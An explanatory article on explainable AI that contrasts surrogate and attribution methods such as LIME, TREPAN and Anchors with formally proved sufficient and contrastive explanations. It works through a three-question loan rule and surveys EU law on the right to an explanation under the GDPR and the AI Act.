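# Explaining a model from its behaviour and from its formal representation

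## Two ways of explaining a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that tries to explain why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. Such a model learns its behaviour from examples and usually stores what it has learned in numbers that no one chose by hand. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) explained that these numbers are hard to read in a neural network because there are hundreds or thousands of them, the effect of one input often depends on the values of others, and the network's internal units need not match any concept a person would recognise. Networks have since grown to billions of parameters, which has not made them easier to read. People still have to give reasons for decisions such as refusing a loan or recommending an operation, and others have to judge whether those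 reasons are good.

There are broadly two ways to explain a model's decision. The first is to study the model's behaviour by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs, and perhaps also computing gradients (how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly) or fitting a simpler model that imitates it. This gives an *indirect explanation*, which is inferred from such evidence without proof that it is true of the model. The second is to write the model out exactly, as logical formulas or mathematical constraints that a program can reason about. This is the model's *formal representation*, and a *formal explanation* is one proved from it for every input in a stated set.

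### A loan rule with three questions

A bank asks each applicant three yes/no questions: whether she has a stable income, whether she has a guarantor, and whether she has existing debt. It approves her if she has a stable income, or if she has a guarantor and no existing debt.

The three questions are the rule's *features*. The rule is a *classifier*, a function that assigns every possible set of answers to a class, here approve or reject. The eight possible combinations of three yes/no answers make up the *input space*. An *instance* is one point in that space together with its class. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, define these four terms for classifiers of any size. A feature can also be an age or the brightness of a pixel.

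| Applicant | Stable income | Guarantor | Existing debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | approve |
| B | yes | yes | yes | approve |
| | yes | no | no | approve |
| | yes | no | yes | approve |
| | no | yes | no | approve |
| | no | yes | yes | reject |
| | no | no | no | reject |
| | no | no | yes | reject |

Five of the eight applicants get the loan. One way to explain why applicant A does is to find a *sufficient reason*, a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. A has two. The first is her income, since all four applicants with an income get the loan. The second is her guarantor together with her lack of debt, since both applicants with that combination get the loan, one with an income and one without. Both values are needed, because an applicant with a guarantor,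 a debt and no income is refused, and so is one with no guarantor, no debt and no income. One decision can therefore have sufficient reasons of different sizes.

Applicant B differs from A only in having debt, which rules out the reason based on the guarantor and leaves his income as the only sufficient reason. A feature is a *relevant feature* for a decision if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason for it, so neither B's debt nor his guarantor is relevant to his approval. His income was enough with or without the debt, so the bank did not weigh one against the other. Debt is relevant to A's approval, though, because not having it is part of one of her reasons. Relevance is therefore a property of the decision on one applicant, not of the rule as a whole.

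People also ask why a model did not decide differently. A *contrastive explanation* is a smallest set of features that can change the decision when their values change and the rest stay fixed. For B, that set contains only income. A would lose her loan only if she lost her income and also either lost her guarantor or took on debt.

### Inferring and proving

Suppose an analyst can submit applications to the bank's system and see the decisions, but cannot see the rule. She starts from A's application and flips one answer at a time. All three variants are approved, so she might report that none of the three features matters. When she does the same with B's application, only flipping income leads to a rejection, and she correctly names income. She cannot tell from these decisions that the method worked for B but failed for A.

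She could submit all eight applications, and the complete table of decisions would be a proof, with nothing left to infer. This quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) studies a classifier that guesses a US congressman's party from 16 yes/no votes. Those votes have 65,536 possible combinations, which is still few enough to enumerate, but 30 yes/no questions have more than a billion. The images of handwritten digits used in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) have 784 pixels each. Even if every pixel were only black or white, the number of possible images would have 237 digits.

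Someone who has the rule doesn't need to do any of this. If income is yes, "income, or guarantor and no debt" is true whatever comes after the "or". This argument covers four applicants without checking any of them, and it would be just as short if fifty conditions followed the "or".

Many indirect methods produce either a stand-in for the model or a list of scores. A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one, over all inputs or near one input. For example, "Approve anyone with an income" would be a surrogate for the loan rule. *Fidelity* is how closely an explanation or surrogate agrees with the model's own outputs on a stated set of inputs. This surrogate matches the loan rule on seven of the eight applicants, so its fidelity is 87.5% over the whole input space, and it is 100% over A and B. But the surrogate omits A's other reason. A *feature attribution* is a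 list of scores, one per input feature, meant to show how much each feature contributed to an output. Some attributions use the *Shapley value*, which is a feature's average marginal contribution over all possible orders of revealing the features. SHAP is the family of methods that uses it.

The two approaches differ in whether an explanation's claim has been proved, and for which inputs. Explanations from behaviour are *post hoc*, meaning that they are computed after training, but so is a sufficient reason that a program proves from a finished network. Both approaches can also use the model's internals. A gradient, for example, is computed directly from the weights, but it proves nothing about inputs farther from the one being explained.

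The range of inputs that a proof covers matters as much as the proof. The *perturbation radius* is the distance from the explained input within which someone claims that a formal explanation holds. If we count the distance between two applicants as the number of answers on which they differ, every applicant within distance one of A gets the loan. One can therefore prove that no feature has to stay fixed within that distance to keep the decision the same. Within distance two, this is false. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing unrestricted sufficient reasons for neural networks, and says that researchers have pursued distance-restricted ones instead. Others apply the same logical definitions to a sample of recorded inputs and outputs, but their proofs cover only that sample.

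Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate the danger of unproved reasons with a story about two friends at a pub. The bank has refused Clive and approved Bessie, citing the same age and income ranges for both. The same conflict can arise under the loan rule. "Has a guarantor and has debt" is true of B, who gets the loan, but also of an applicant without an income, who does not. A sufficient reason cannot fit both, because its proof covers every applicant with the listed values. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite earlier tests in which such conflicts occurred up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. That figure is a maximum, and both men helped to develop the rival approach, but it follows from the definitions alone that such conflicts are possible.

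### Solvers and verifiers

A solver is a program that takes a list of constraints and either finds values that satisfy all of them or proves that none exist. To prove that income is sufficient for A, we can have the solver search for a rejected applicant who has an income. There is none, so the claim holds. To test whether lack of debt is enough on its own, we can have it search for a rejected applicant without debt. The solver returns the one with no income and no guarantor, so lack of debt is not enough. Solvers differ in the constraints they accept. Satisfiability (SAT) solvers work on yes/no variables, satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers can also handle arithmetic, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) solvers handle linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers.

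A *verifier* is a program that proves that a property holds for every input in a region, or finds an input that breaks it. It may use a solver, but simple arithmetic is sometimes enough. Suppose the bank replaces its written rule with a single artificial neuron. The neuron counts yes as 1 and no as 0, gives income a weight of 2, guarantor a weight of 1 and debt a weight of −1, and approves when the total exceeds 0.5. It makes the same eight decisions as the rule. If income is fixed at 1 and each of the other inputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the total is between 1 and 3. This is always above 0.5, so approval is certain. If only the guarantor is fixed at 1, the total can be anywhere between 0 and 3, so approval is not guaranteed.

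With more layers, this arithmetic can fail to confirm true claims. Suppose one internal unit is on exactly when the applicant has debt, and another exactly when she has none. Exactly one of the two is always on, but a verifier that tracks each unit's range separately has to allow for the possibility that both are on or neither is. A verifier that may fail to decide a claim in this way is called *incomplete*, but any claim it does prove is true.

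### How the distinction arose

In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) traces the study of explanation in AI to the 1970s and 1980s. Expert systems of that period were programs built from hand-written rules. MYCIN, a research prototype from the early 1970s for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the rules that had contributed to a diagnosis. Those rules had produced the diagnosis, so nobody had to infer the program's logic from its answers.

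A faithful record can still be longer than necessary. If the bank's program checked debt first and then income, its record for B would read "has debt, has income, approve", even though the debt condition is unnecessary. Decision trees, which sort cases through a sequence of such checks, often have this fault. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev cite experiments on trees from leading learning programs in which often more than 80% of the paths contained unnecessary conditions.

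Neural networks had no hand-written rules to list, so from the late 1980s researchers tried to recover rules from trained networks, which was called rule extraction. Craven describes much of the early work as a search. With *n* yes/no inputs there are 3ⁿ candidate rules that join conditions by "and", because a rule can require a yes on each input, require a no, or leave the input out. The loan rule has 27 candidates, and only A's two sufficient reasons guarantee approval without any superfluous conditions. Larger networks had too many candidates to check them all, so researchers used shortcuts. In 1988, Saito and Nakano tested each candidate with two runs of the network, so their method could accept rules that did not hold. Two later methods were incomplete verifiers, though they were not called that. Gallant's, from 1993, passed ranges of values through the weights, much as in the neuron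 above, and by Craven's account accepted only valid rules but missed some of the more general ones. Thrun's, from 1995, used linear programming to tighten the ranges and could confirm rules that Gallant's could not.

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle's *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) gave the field its taxonomy of methods for extracting rules from neural networks. One of its criteria is "translucency", the extent to which a method examines the network's individual units. The online guide *Understanding the data* lists this criterion alongside the rules' expressive power and quality. "Pedagogical" methods query the network and learn from its outputs, while "decompositional" methods use its weights to extract rules unit by unit.

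In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1994) argued for querying the network by treating rule extraction as a learning problem. Their later algorithm, TREPAN, generates new inputs, has the network label them and grows a decision tree from the labels. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, they tested it on four datasets, and the trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of the test examples. This is respectable fidelity, but it doesn't prove that a tree matches its network on every input. Methods that examined the network's internals didn't automatically provide proof either. Craven and Shavlik noted that several competing algorithms assumed each hidden unit could be accurately approximated by an on/off unit. The methods of the 1990s were divided by what they examined, and either kind could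 fall short of proof.

Querying returned between 2016 and 2018 with LIME, SHAP and Anchors, which became much more widely used than the earlier methods. LIME fits a simple model to the original model's outputs near one input, and Anchors looks for conditions under which the output is highly likely to stay the same. All three work with almost any model because they use only its outputs, but this also means they cannot guarantee what the model does on untested inputs.

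Logic-based explanations of machine-learning models appeared at the end of the same period. Shih and colleagues worked on Bayesian network classifiers, which compute the probability of a class and answer yes above a threshold. Such a classifier amounts to a function from features to yes or no. They converted it into a decision diagram, a flowchart of feature tests that gives the same answer as the classifier on every input, and computed sufficient reasons from the diagram. In one example, a university admissions classifier uses four yes/no features. For an applicant with all four in her favour, it computes a 0.997 probability of admission. She has three sufficient reasons, which can't be determined from that probability alone: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and a passed exam; or a first application, a passed exam and good grades.

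Ignatiev and colleagues avoided the conversion in a paper released later in 2018 and presented at a conference in early 2019. Their method requires only that the model can be expressed as constraints and that a solver can answer queries about it. They tested it on small neural networks with one hidden layer. The two groups independently arrived at equivalent definitions, under the names "PI-explanation" and "abductive explanation", and the same concept is also called a "sufficient reason".

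Both papers also used the congressional voting data. For one Republican's record, Shih and colleagues found 30 sufficient reasons, the shortest of which cite nine of the 16 votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the data and obtained reasons of three to five votes. They counted the shorter reasons in favour of their approach, though they suggested that the networks might simply generalise better. The comparison doesn't support their approach, because Shih and colleagues had already found the shortest reasons for their classifier, and no solver could have found shorter ones. The reasons are shorter because the networks are different models, in which fewer votes are enough to determine this congressman's predicted party.

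## Deciding what the explanation must establish

Anyone who has to explain a decision, or judge someone else's explanation of it, should settle which question the explanation must answer before choosing a method, because a correct answer can still be useless to the person who asked. The choice of method also depends on how much of the model they can inspect and whether the bank needs such a complicated model at all. The law may also require the bank to tell applicants certain things, whichever method it prefers.

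### Four questions about a decision

"Why did the bank decide this?" calls for a sufficient reason. "Why didn't it decide otherwise?" calls for a contrastive explanation. "What would change the decision?" calls for a *counterfactual*, a specific alternative input for which the model decides differently. "Does the model ever do this?" concerns the whole model, as a regulator might ask whether the bank ever refuses someone with a stable income.

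Applicant C has a guarantor and existing debt but no stable income, and the bank refuses her a loan. Her lack of stable income together with her debt is the only sufficient reason, since nobody with that combination gets the loan. She has two contrastive explanations, income and debt, because changing either one would get her the loan. Both are correct, but if C could pay off her debt next month and has no prospect of a job, only the explanation about debt is useful to her.

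With yes/no questions, a contrastive explanation also gives the counterfactual, because each answer has only one alternative. If the bank instead asked for monthly income in euros, the contrastive explanation would still only name income, while C would want to know how much she has to earn. Marques-Silva warned in 2026 that the two kinds of explanation may differ, although some researchers use the terms interchangeably.

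The questions also differ in what it takes to answer them. Let v be the application to explain, x any possible application, and κ(x) the decision on x. For a set S of features, Marques-Silva's conditions amount to the following:

- S fixes the decision if κ(x) = κ(v) for *every* x that agrees with v on the features in S.
- S can change the decision if κ(x) ≠ κ(v) for *some* x that agrees with v on all the features outside S.

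A sufficient reason is a minimal set of features that meets the "every" condition, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set that meets the "some" condition. A single example can prove a "some" claim but can only refute an "every" claim. Questions about the whole model also take both forms. One approved applicant without an income proves that the bank sometimes lends to such people, but "the bank never refuses anyone with an income" is a claim about every applicant with an income.

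The reasons why and the reasons why not constrain each other. To reverse applicant A's approval, a change must alter at least one feature in each of her two sufficient reasons, so each of her contrastive explanations contains income and one of the other two features. Marques-Silva notes that the converse also holds, so a complete list of either kind determines the other.

If the model's output is a number, the explainer also has to decide how large a difference counts. Marques-Silva treats two outputs as the same if they differ by at most a tolerance, δ. The single neuron that could replace the loan rule gives A a total of 3, from 2 points for income and 1 for her guarantor. Her income alone guarantees approval, but her total could fall to 1 if she lost her guarantor and took on debt. Her income is therefore a sufficient reason for her total when δ is 2. When δ is 1, a sufficient reason must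 also include either her guarantor or her lack of debt. A bank that sets interest rates from the total can't simply explain them with its reasons for approving the loan.

### What each level of access can settle

Most applicants know only their own answers and the bank's decision. An analyst may also have *query access*, the ability to submit invented applications. She may get gradients too, or the full weights together with the *preprocessing*, the code that turns an application form into the numbers the model receives.

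Queries are better suited to answering "why not?" than "why?". The analyst needs three queries to show that income and guarantor together form a contrastive explanation for A, because she only has to check that changing both answers leads to a refusal and that changing either one alone does not. Three would be enough even if the form had fifty questions. To prove that income is sufficient, however, she has to keep it fixed and try every combination of the other answers, which soon becomes impractical as the form grows. If the features are amounts of money or pixel brightnesses, even a small contrastive explanation is hard to prove with queries, because each feature has too many values to try.

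Gradients help the analyst decide which inputs to try, but they rarely establish anything by themselves. The gradient of the neuron's total consists of the same three weights for every applicant, so it cannot by itself show that debt is relevant to A's approval but not to B's. If the analyst knew that the model was a single neuron, she could reconstruct its total from the gradient and one output, but she cannot learn that it is a single neuron from the gradient at one input.

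With the weights, she can write down the formal representation and prove claims about inputs that nobody has tried, but she also needs the preprocessing. Suppose the form asks for monthly income, and a script converts the answer to "yes" or "no" for "stable income", treating a blank field as "no". A proof from the weights might correctly establish that the "no" was part of the reason for refusing C, but it would not show that C was refused because the income field was blank.

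| Question | Queries only | Queries and gradients | Weights and preprocessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this decision? | Can refute a proposed reason; can prove one only by trying every combination of the other features | Same, with a better idea of where to look for counterexamples | Can prove or refute a reason |
| Why not another? | Can show that a set of changes works; can rule out smaller sets only if there are few values to try | Same, usually with a faster search | Can also prove that no smaller part of the set works |
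| What would change it? | Can find and confirm an alternative, but usually not prove that it is the nearest | Same, usually with a faster search | Can also prove that no nearer alternative exists |
| Does the model ever do this? | Can prove "yes" with an example; can prove "never" only by trying every input | Same, usually with a faster search | Can prove either answer |

The last column describes what is possible in principle. For a large model, the solver may not finish.

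### Whether the model needs to be opaque

All of this is easier if people can read the model directly. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). She argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead. The surrogate "Approve anyone with an income", for example, is wrong about one of the eight applicants, and someone who sees only the surrogate cannot tell which one.

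Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models have to be less accurate. She wrote that simple and complicated models often perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful features. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula, which US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Florida, a list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

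Her argument about imperfect explanations applies to surrogates but not to sufficient reasons. "Everyone with an income gets the loan" covers only applicants with an income and is true of all of them. It is simpler than the loan rule because it covers fewer people, not because it approximates the rule. Her point about accuracy doesn't depend on this distinction. If a readable model performs just as well, the bank has little reason to use an opaque one.

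The main reply from researchers in formal explanation is that people can misread even a readable model. In a decision tree, the obvious explanation for a decision is the path of tests that leads to it. Suppose the bank writes its rule as a tree that tests guarantor first, then debt if there is a guarantor, and income only if it still needs to. The tree has five paths:

| Path | Decision | Conditions that suffice |
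|---|---|---|
| guarantor, no debt | approve | guarantor, no debt |
| guarantor, debt, income | approve | income |
| guarantor, debt, no income | reject | debt, no income |
| no guarantor, income | approve | income |
| no guarantor, no income | reject | no guarantor, no income |

The second path, which applicant B follows, has three conditions, but his income alone is enough. If he treats the path as the explanation, he may think he has to keep his guarantor and perhaps go on paying for one. He may even wonder whether his debt helped. Two other paths also contain a condition that makes no difference.

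No tree that tests one feature at a time can avoid the problem for this rule. Whichever feature it tests first appears on every path, and each of the three features is irrelevant to some applicant's decision. If the bank tested income first, for example, B's path would contain only income, but the path for an applicant with no income, a guarantor and no debt would include "no income", which is irrelevant to her approval.

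The three conditions on B's path guarantee his approval, but not all of them are necessary. Marques-Silva cites results showing that there is no fixed limit to the number of unnecessary features on a tree path, and says that researchers have found similar problems in other models considered readable. The experiments on learned trees mentioned earlier suggest that unnecessary conditions are common in practice.

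There is also evidence from outside formal explanation that people can misuse readable models. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 participants across a series of experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model calculated its predictions, while others used the same model without seeing the calculation. Participants who saw a transparent model with few features were better at predicting its output. However, seeing the calculation made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, perhaps because it gave them too much to look at.

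In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022) argue that accurate simple models may often exist, because when a great many models fit a dataset almost equally well, a simple one is likely to be among them. They suggest that a practical sign of this is several different learning methods reaching similar accuracy on the data. This sign gives a bank reason to look for a simple model, though it doesn't guarantee that one exists. The bank can then compare any simple model it finds with its opaque model on past applications.

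Formal explanation has itself produced some evidence in favour of readable models. Marques-Silva points out that fast algorithms can remove the surplus conditions from a decision tree's path and leave a sufficient reason, whereas the same task is computationally hard for large collections of trees and has remained a challenge for neural networks. Marques-Silva's later claim that proposals to use interpretable models have been "largely discredited" is therefore too strong. The redundancy results show that a tree's path is a poor explanation, but not that the bank would do better with a neural network, for which a good explanation is much harder to compute.

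### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights when an organisation makes a fully automated decision about them that has legal or similarly serious effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to be told what the processing means for them. In many cases, Article 22 also gives them the right to have a human intervene, to put their side and to contest the decision.

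The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22) explains what this information has to contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score. According to the court in Vienna that heard her case, the information she received even suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the decision.

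An expert appointed by the Viennese court said that CK needed at least four things: the personal data the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the answer. Together, this is close to full access to the model and its preprocessing, plus a sample of its outputs.

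The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and a company cannot excuse itself by pointing to the complexity of its system. The explanation must let her understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

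For credit profiles, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result, which answers the question of what would change the decision. The bank could tell C that she would have got the loan without her debt, and confirm this with one query. The Court offered such an explanation as one the Viennese court might accept, so it did not make counterfactuals compulsory.

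Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret allowed it to withhold further information. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that makes this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The same applies when the information includes other people's personal data. EU countries cannot decide the matter in advance, as Austria had done with a law that generally denied access where it would compromise a trade secret. An authority or court could therefore obtain enough information to have an expert prove an explanation correct, even if the applicant never sees the formula.

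The judgment does not require such a proof. The explanation must describe the procedure "actually applied", so a plausible account of some other procedure is not enough, and the Court said that Dun & Bradstreet must explain how the actual profiling reached its result. The Viennese court had also asked whether the information must be full enough for CK to check that the decision was really based on it. The Court of Justice did not include this requirement in its answer, which mentions only a separate right, elsewhere in Article 15, to check that one's personal data are correct. An indirect explanation can therefore be lawful if it is true and clear. Proof does not guarantee that an explanation is adequate, because sufficient reasons can be too long for a person to follow, as Marques-Silva acknowledges.

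The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation, the text of which is reproduced in RGPD's *Article 86*. It applies to decisions based on output from most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this right does not require the decision to be purely automated, so it could cover a loan officer who refuses C after looking at a score.

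Article 86 doesn't require a proof either, and a truthful account of how the officer used the score might satisfy it. An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it overlaps with the GDPR right and covers only high-risk systems. The European consumer organisation BEUC wants more from Article 86, and says in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. This is a campaigning position, but it resembles the purpose that the Court of Justice has found in the GDPR.

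It is now less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), from Austria's social affairs ministry, gave the date as 2 August 2026. On 27 July 2026, an amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), this law kept the Act's general start date but postponed the requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses affected.

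In practice, loan applicants probably cannot use the right to an explanation in Article 86 until 2 December 2027, although the Omnibus text from the Council of the EU (2026) does not settle the point. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, which keeps the general date, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postpones the first three sections of Chapter III, which include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk.

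Under the amended Act, a high-risk system already in use before the postponed rules start is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private bank that keeps its current loan model could therefore remain outside Article 86. C would then have to rely on the GDPR, and could do so only if the bank's decision was purely automated.

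## Fitting a simpler model or rule to the model's answers

Someone who can only query a model can still explain its behaviour by choosing inputs, recording the model's answers and fitting a simpler model or rule to them. The simpler model, called a surrogate, can approximate the original model as a whole or only its behaviour near a single input. A rule gives conditions under which the original model nearly always makes the same decision. The explanation therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as on the model.

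### A tree that imitates the whole model

TREPAN, a 1990s algorithm that learns a decision tree from a neural network's answers, is an early example of a global surrogate. An ordinary tree-learning program has only its training examples, and each test splits them into smaller groups, so it must choose the lowest tests from only a few cases. TREPAN can generate as many cases as it needs, and Craven and Shavlik made it consider at least 1,000 before choosing each test.

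They also limited each tree to 15 tests. TREPAN adds each test where it should raise fidelity most. For each unfinished branch, it multiplies the estimated share of inputs that reach the branch by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree, then extends the branch with the highest product. A single test can check whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold. Two such tests can express the loan rule exactly: "has an income" and, for applicants without one, "at least two of (has a guarantor, has no debt)".

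TREPAN ends a branch once it has sampled enough inputs to be 95% confident that at least 95% of those reaching the branch belong to one class, so some inputs that reach a finished branch may belong to another. On a heart-disease dataset, the trees classified 81.8% of test patients correctly, compared with 84.5% for the networks they imitated and 71.0% for trees that a standard program learned directly from the patient data. A surrogate that is accurate on average can still be wrong about an individual patient.

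### LIME: a linear model near one input

A simple model usually cannot imitate a complex one everywhere, but it may be able to do so near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, built LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) on this idea. It works in four steps:

1. Make many altered copies of the input. In a text, LIME removes random words; in an image, it greys out patches; in a table, it replaces values with random ones.
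2. Query the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance from the original.
4. Fit a linear model with few non-zero coefficients to the weighted answers, and report the coefficients.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g, from a family G, that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the original model, x is the input to explain, and z is an altered copy of x. The list z′ uses ones and zeros to record which parts of x the copy keeps. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice limits the number of features to K. The weight πₓ(z) is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the *kernel width*, which determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Finding the best K features is intractable, so LIME first selects K features with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients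 to zero, and then fits the linear model using only those features.

With 5,000 samples, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a collection of 1,000 decision trees. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses. They applied it to readable models that used at most ten words to classify a product review, and on average it recovered more than 90% of those words. A rival method that removed words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, because removing one word often didn't change the prediction, just as no single change makes the model deny applicant A's loan.

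In another experiment, LIME's developers deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. LIME can help people notice a crude error like this one. Giving an applicant an accurate account of the decision about her is harder, because the explanation must do more than point to roughly the right part of the input.

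The only claim made in a LIME explanation is that a linear model fits the original model's answers well on a weighted sample. How much we can learn about the decision from this fit depends on the weights and the sample.

### How the kernel width changes the answer

Suppose LIME explains the loan rule, with 1 standing for "yes" and "approve" and 0 for "no" and "reject". If the sample consists of all eight applicants and each has the same weight, the best linear fit is

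0.25 + 0.75 × income + 0.25 × guarantor − 0.25 × debt

Each coefficient is the difference between two approval rates. All four applicants with an income get the loan, and so does one of the four without, so the coefficient for income is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The fit accounts for about 73% of the variance in the decisions (R² ≈ 0.73), but it gives A a value of 1.25, although the rule's output is never more than 1.

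At the other extreme, only the applicant and the three people who differ from her in one answer have any weight. Between the two, one could halve a person's weight for each answer on which they differ. The coefficients for A and B are then as follows:

| Weighting | Applicant | Income | Guarantor | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight equally | A | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| | B | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
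| Halved for each difference | A | 0.56 | 0.22 | −0.22 |
| | B | 0.78 | 0.11 | −0.22 |
| At most one difference | A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, A and B get the same explanation. In it, B's guarantor counts for him and his debt counts against him, although neither is relevant to his approval. The narrowest weighting amounts to flipping one answer at a time, so it again gets B right but identifies no relevant features for A. No width in between works for both, because B's two irrelevant features get non-zero coefficients as long as more distant applicants have any weight, and all of A's coefficients are zero once those applicants have none. The analyst also can't choose the width by checking the fit, because the narrowest model for A matches all four decisions perfectly.

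The meaning of the coefficients thus depends on the kernel width. With a narrow width, they describe what happens when one answer changes, whereas a wide one makes them describe how approval rates differ among applicants in general, which may have little to do with the person who asked.

The width also affects LIME's explanations of linear models, which should be easy to explain. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed a slightly simplified version of LIME for tables and proved that, with enough samples, each of its coefficients is proportional to the linear model's gradient in that feature. Features that the model ignores therefore get coefficients close to zero. But the constant of proportionality depends on the width and differs between features. In one experiment, both features of the model 10x₁ − 10x₂ mattered equally, but their theoretical coefficients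 were about 11.4 and −4.1 with a width of 1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg advised against reading much into the size of the coefficients, and they had no principled way to choose the width.

Most users probably keep the default width. Garreau and von Luxburg's *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) gives it as √(0.75*d) for a table with *d* features. Under its weight formula, a sample that differs from the original in every feature still gets about half the weight of an exact copy. This is a very broad definition of "local", but at much narrower widths the coefficients need far more samples to settle, and *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) found that a theory of LIME for text became unreliable at small widths.

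### Random seeds and unrealistic inputs

LIME usually works from a random sample, so two runs with different seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the samples. However, *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argued that users should not overlook the uncertainty in LIME's training.

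Suppose LIME explains the loan rule by drawing 25 applicants at random, with all eight combinations equally likely and equally weighted. The guarantor's coefficient should be 0.25, but its standard error is about 0.1. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend taking more samples. With 5,000, LIME's default, the standard error is below 0.01.

More samples don't always help, though. If A's explanation can include only two features, LIME has to leave out either her guarantor or her lack of debt. The two are equally important, so about half the seeds will produce one explanation and half the other, however large the sample is. An explanation with all three features would avoid this but would be longer.

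LIME's explanation also depends on how it alters the input. By default, the version for tables divides each numerical feature's range into four bins that hold equal shares of the data. It then picks a bin for each feature at random and draws a value from it. The coefficients depend only on the bins that contain the applicant's values. Two applicants with slightly different incomes can therefore get the same explanation, while a third who earns a little more but falls into the next bin can get a very different one.

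LIME also samples each feature separately, which destroys any correlation between features. If a bank's form asked for age and years of employment, the sample could include a 19-year-old who had worked for thirty years. LIME would fit its coefficients partly to the bank model's answer for her, even though the model has probably never been given such an applicant and never will be. TREPAN has a similar weakness because it also models each feature's distribution separately.

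### Anchors: rules with a stated precision

A linear explanation doesn't specify which other inputs it applies to. In an example from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Anchors* (2018), LIME gives "not" a positive weight in a film review that contains "not bad", and a reader might wrongly expect "not" to count as positive in other reviews. The Anchors method instead returns a rule, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts 'positive'".

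Two quantities describe such a rule, and both depend on a *perturbation distribution*, which is the method's way of generating random inputs:

- **Precision** is the probability that the model makes the same decision as for the original input, among random inputs that satisfy the rule.
- **Coverage** is the probability that a random input satisfies the rule at all.

A rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. The method selects the anchor with the greatest coverage among those it finds. If all eight loan applicants are equally likely, "has an income" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 50%. "Has a guarantor and no debt" also has a precision of 100%, but its coverage is 25%. The method therefore selects A's income as her anchor and does not report her other sufficient reason.

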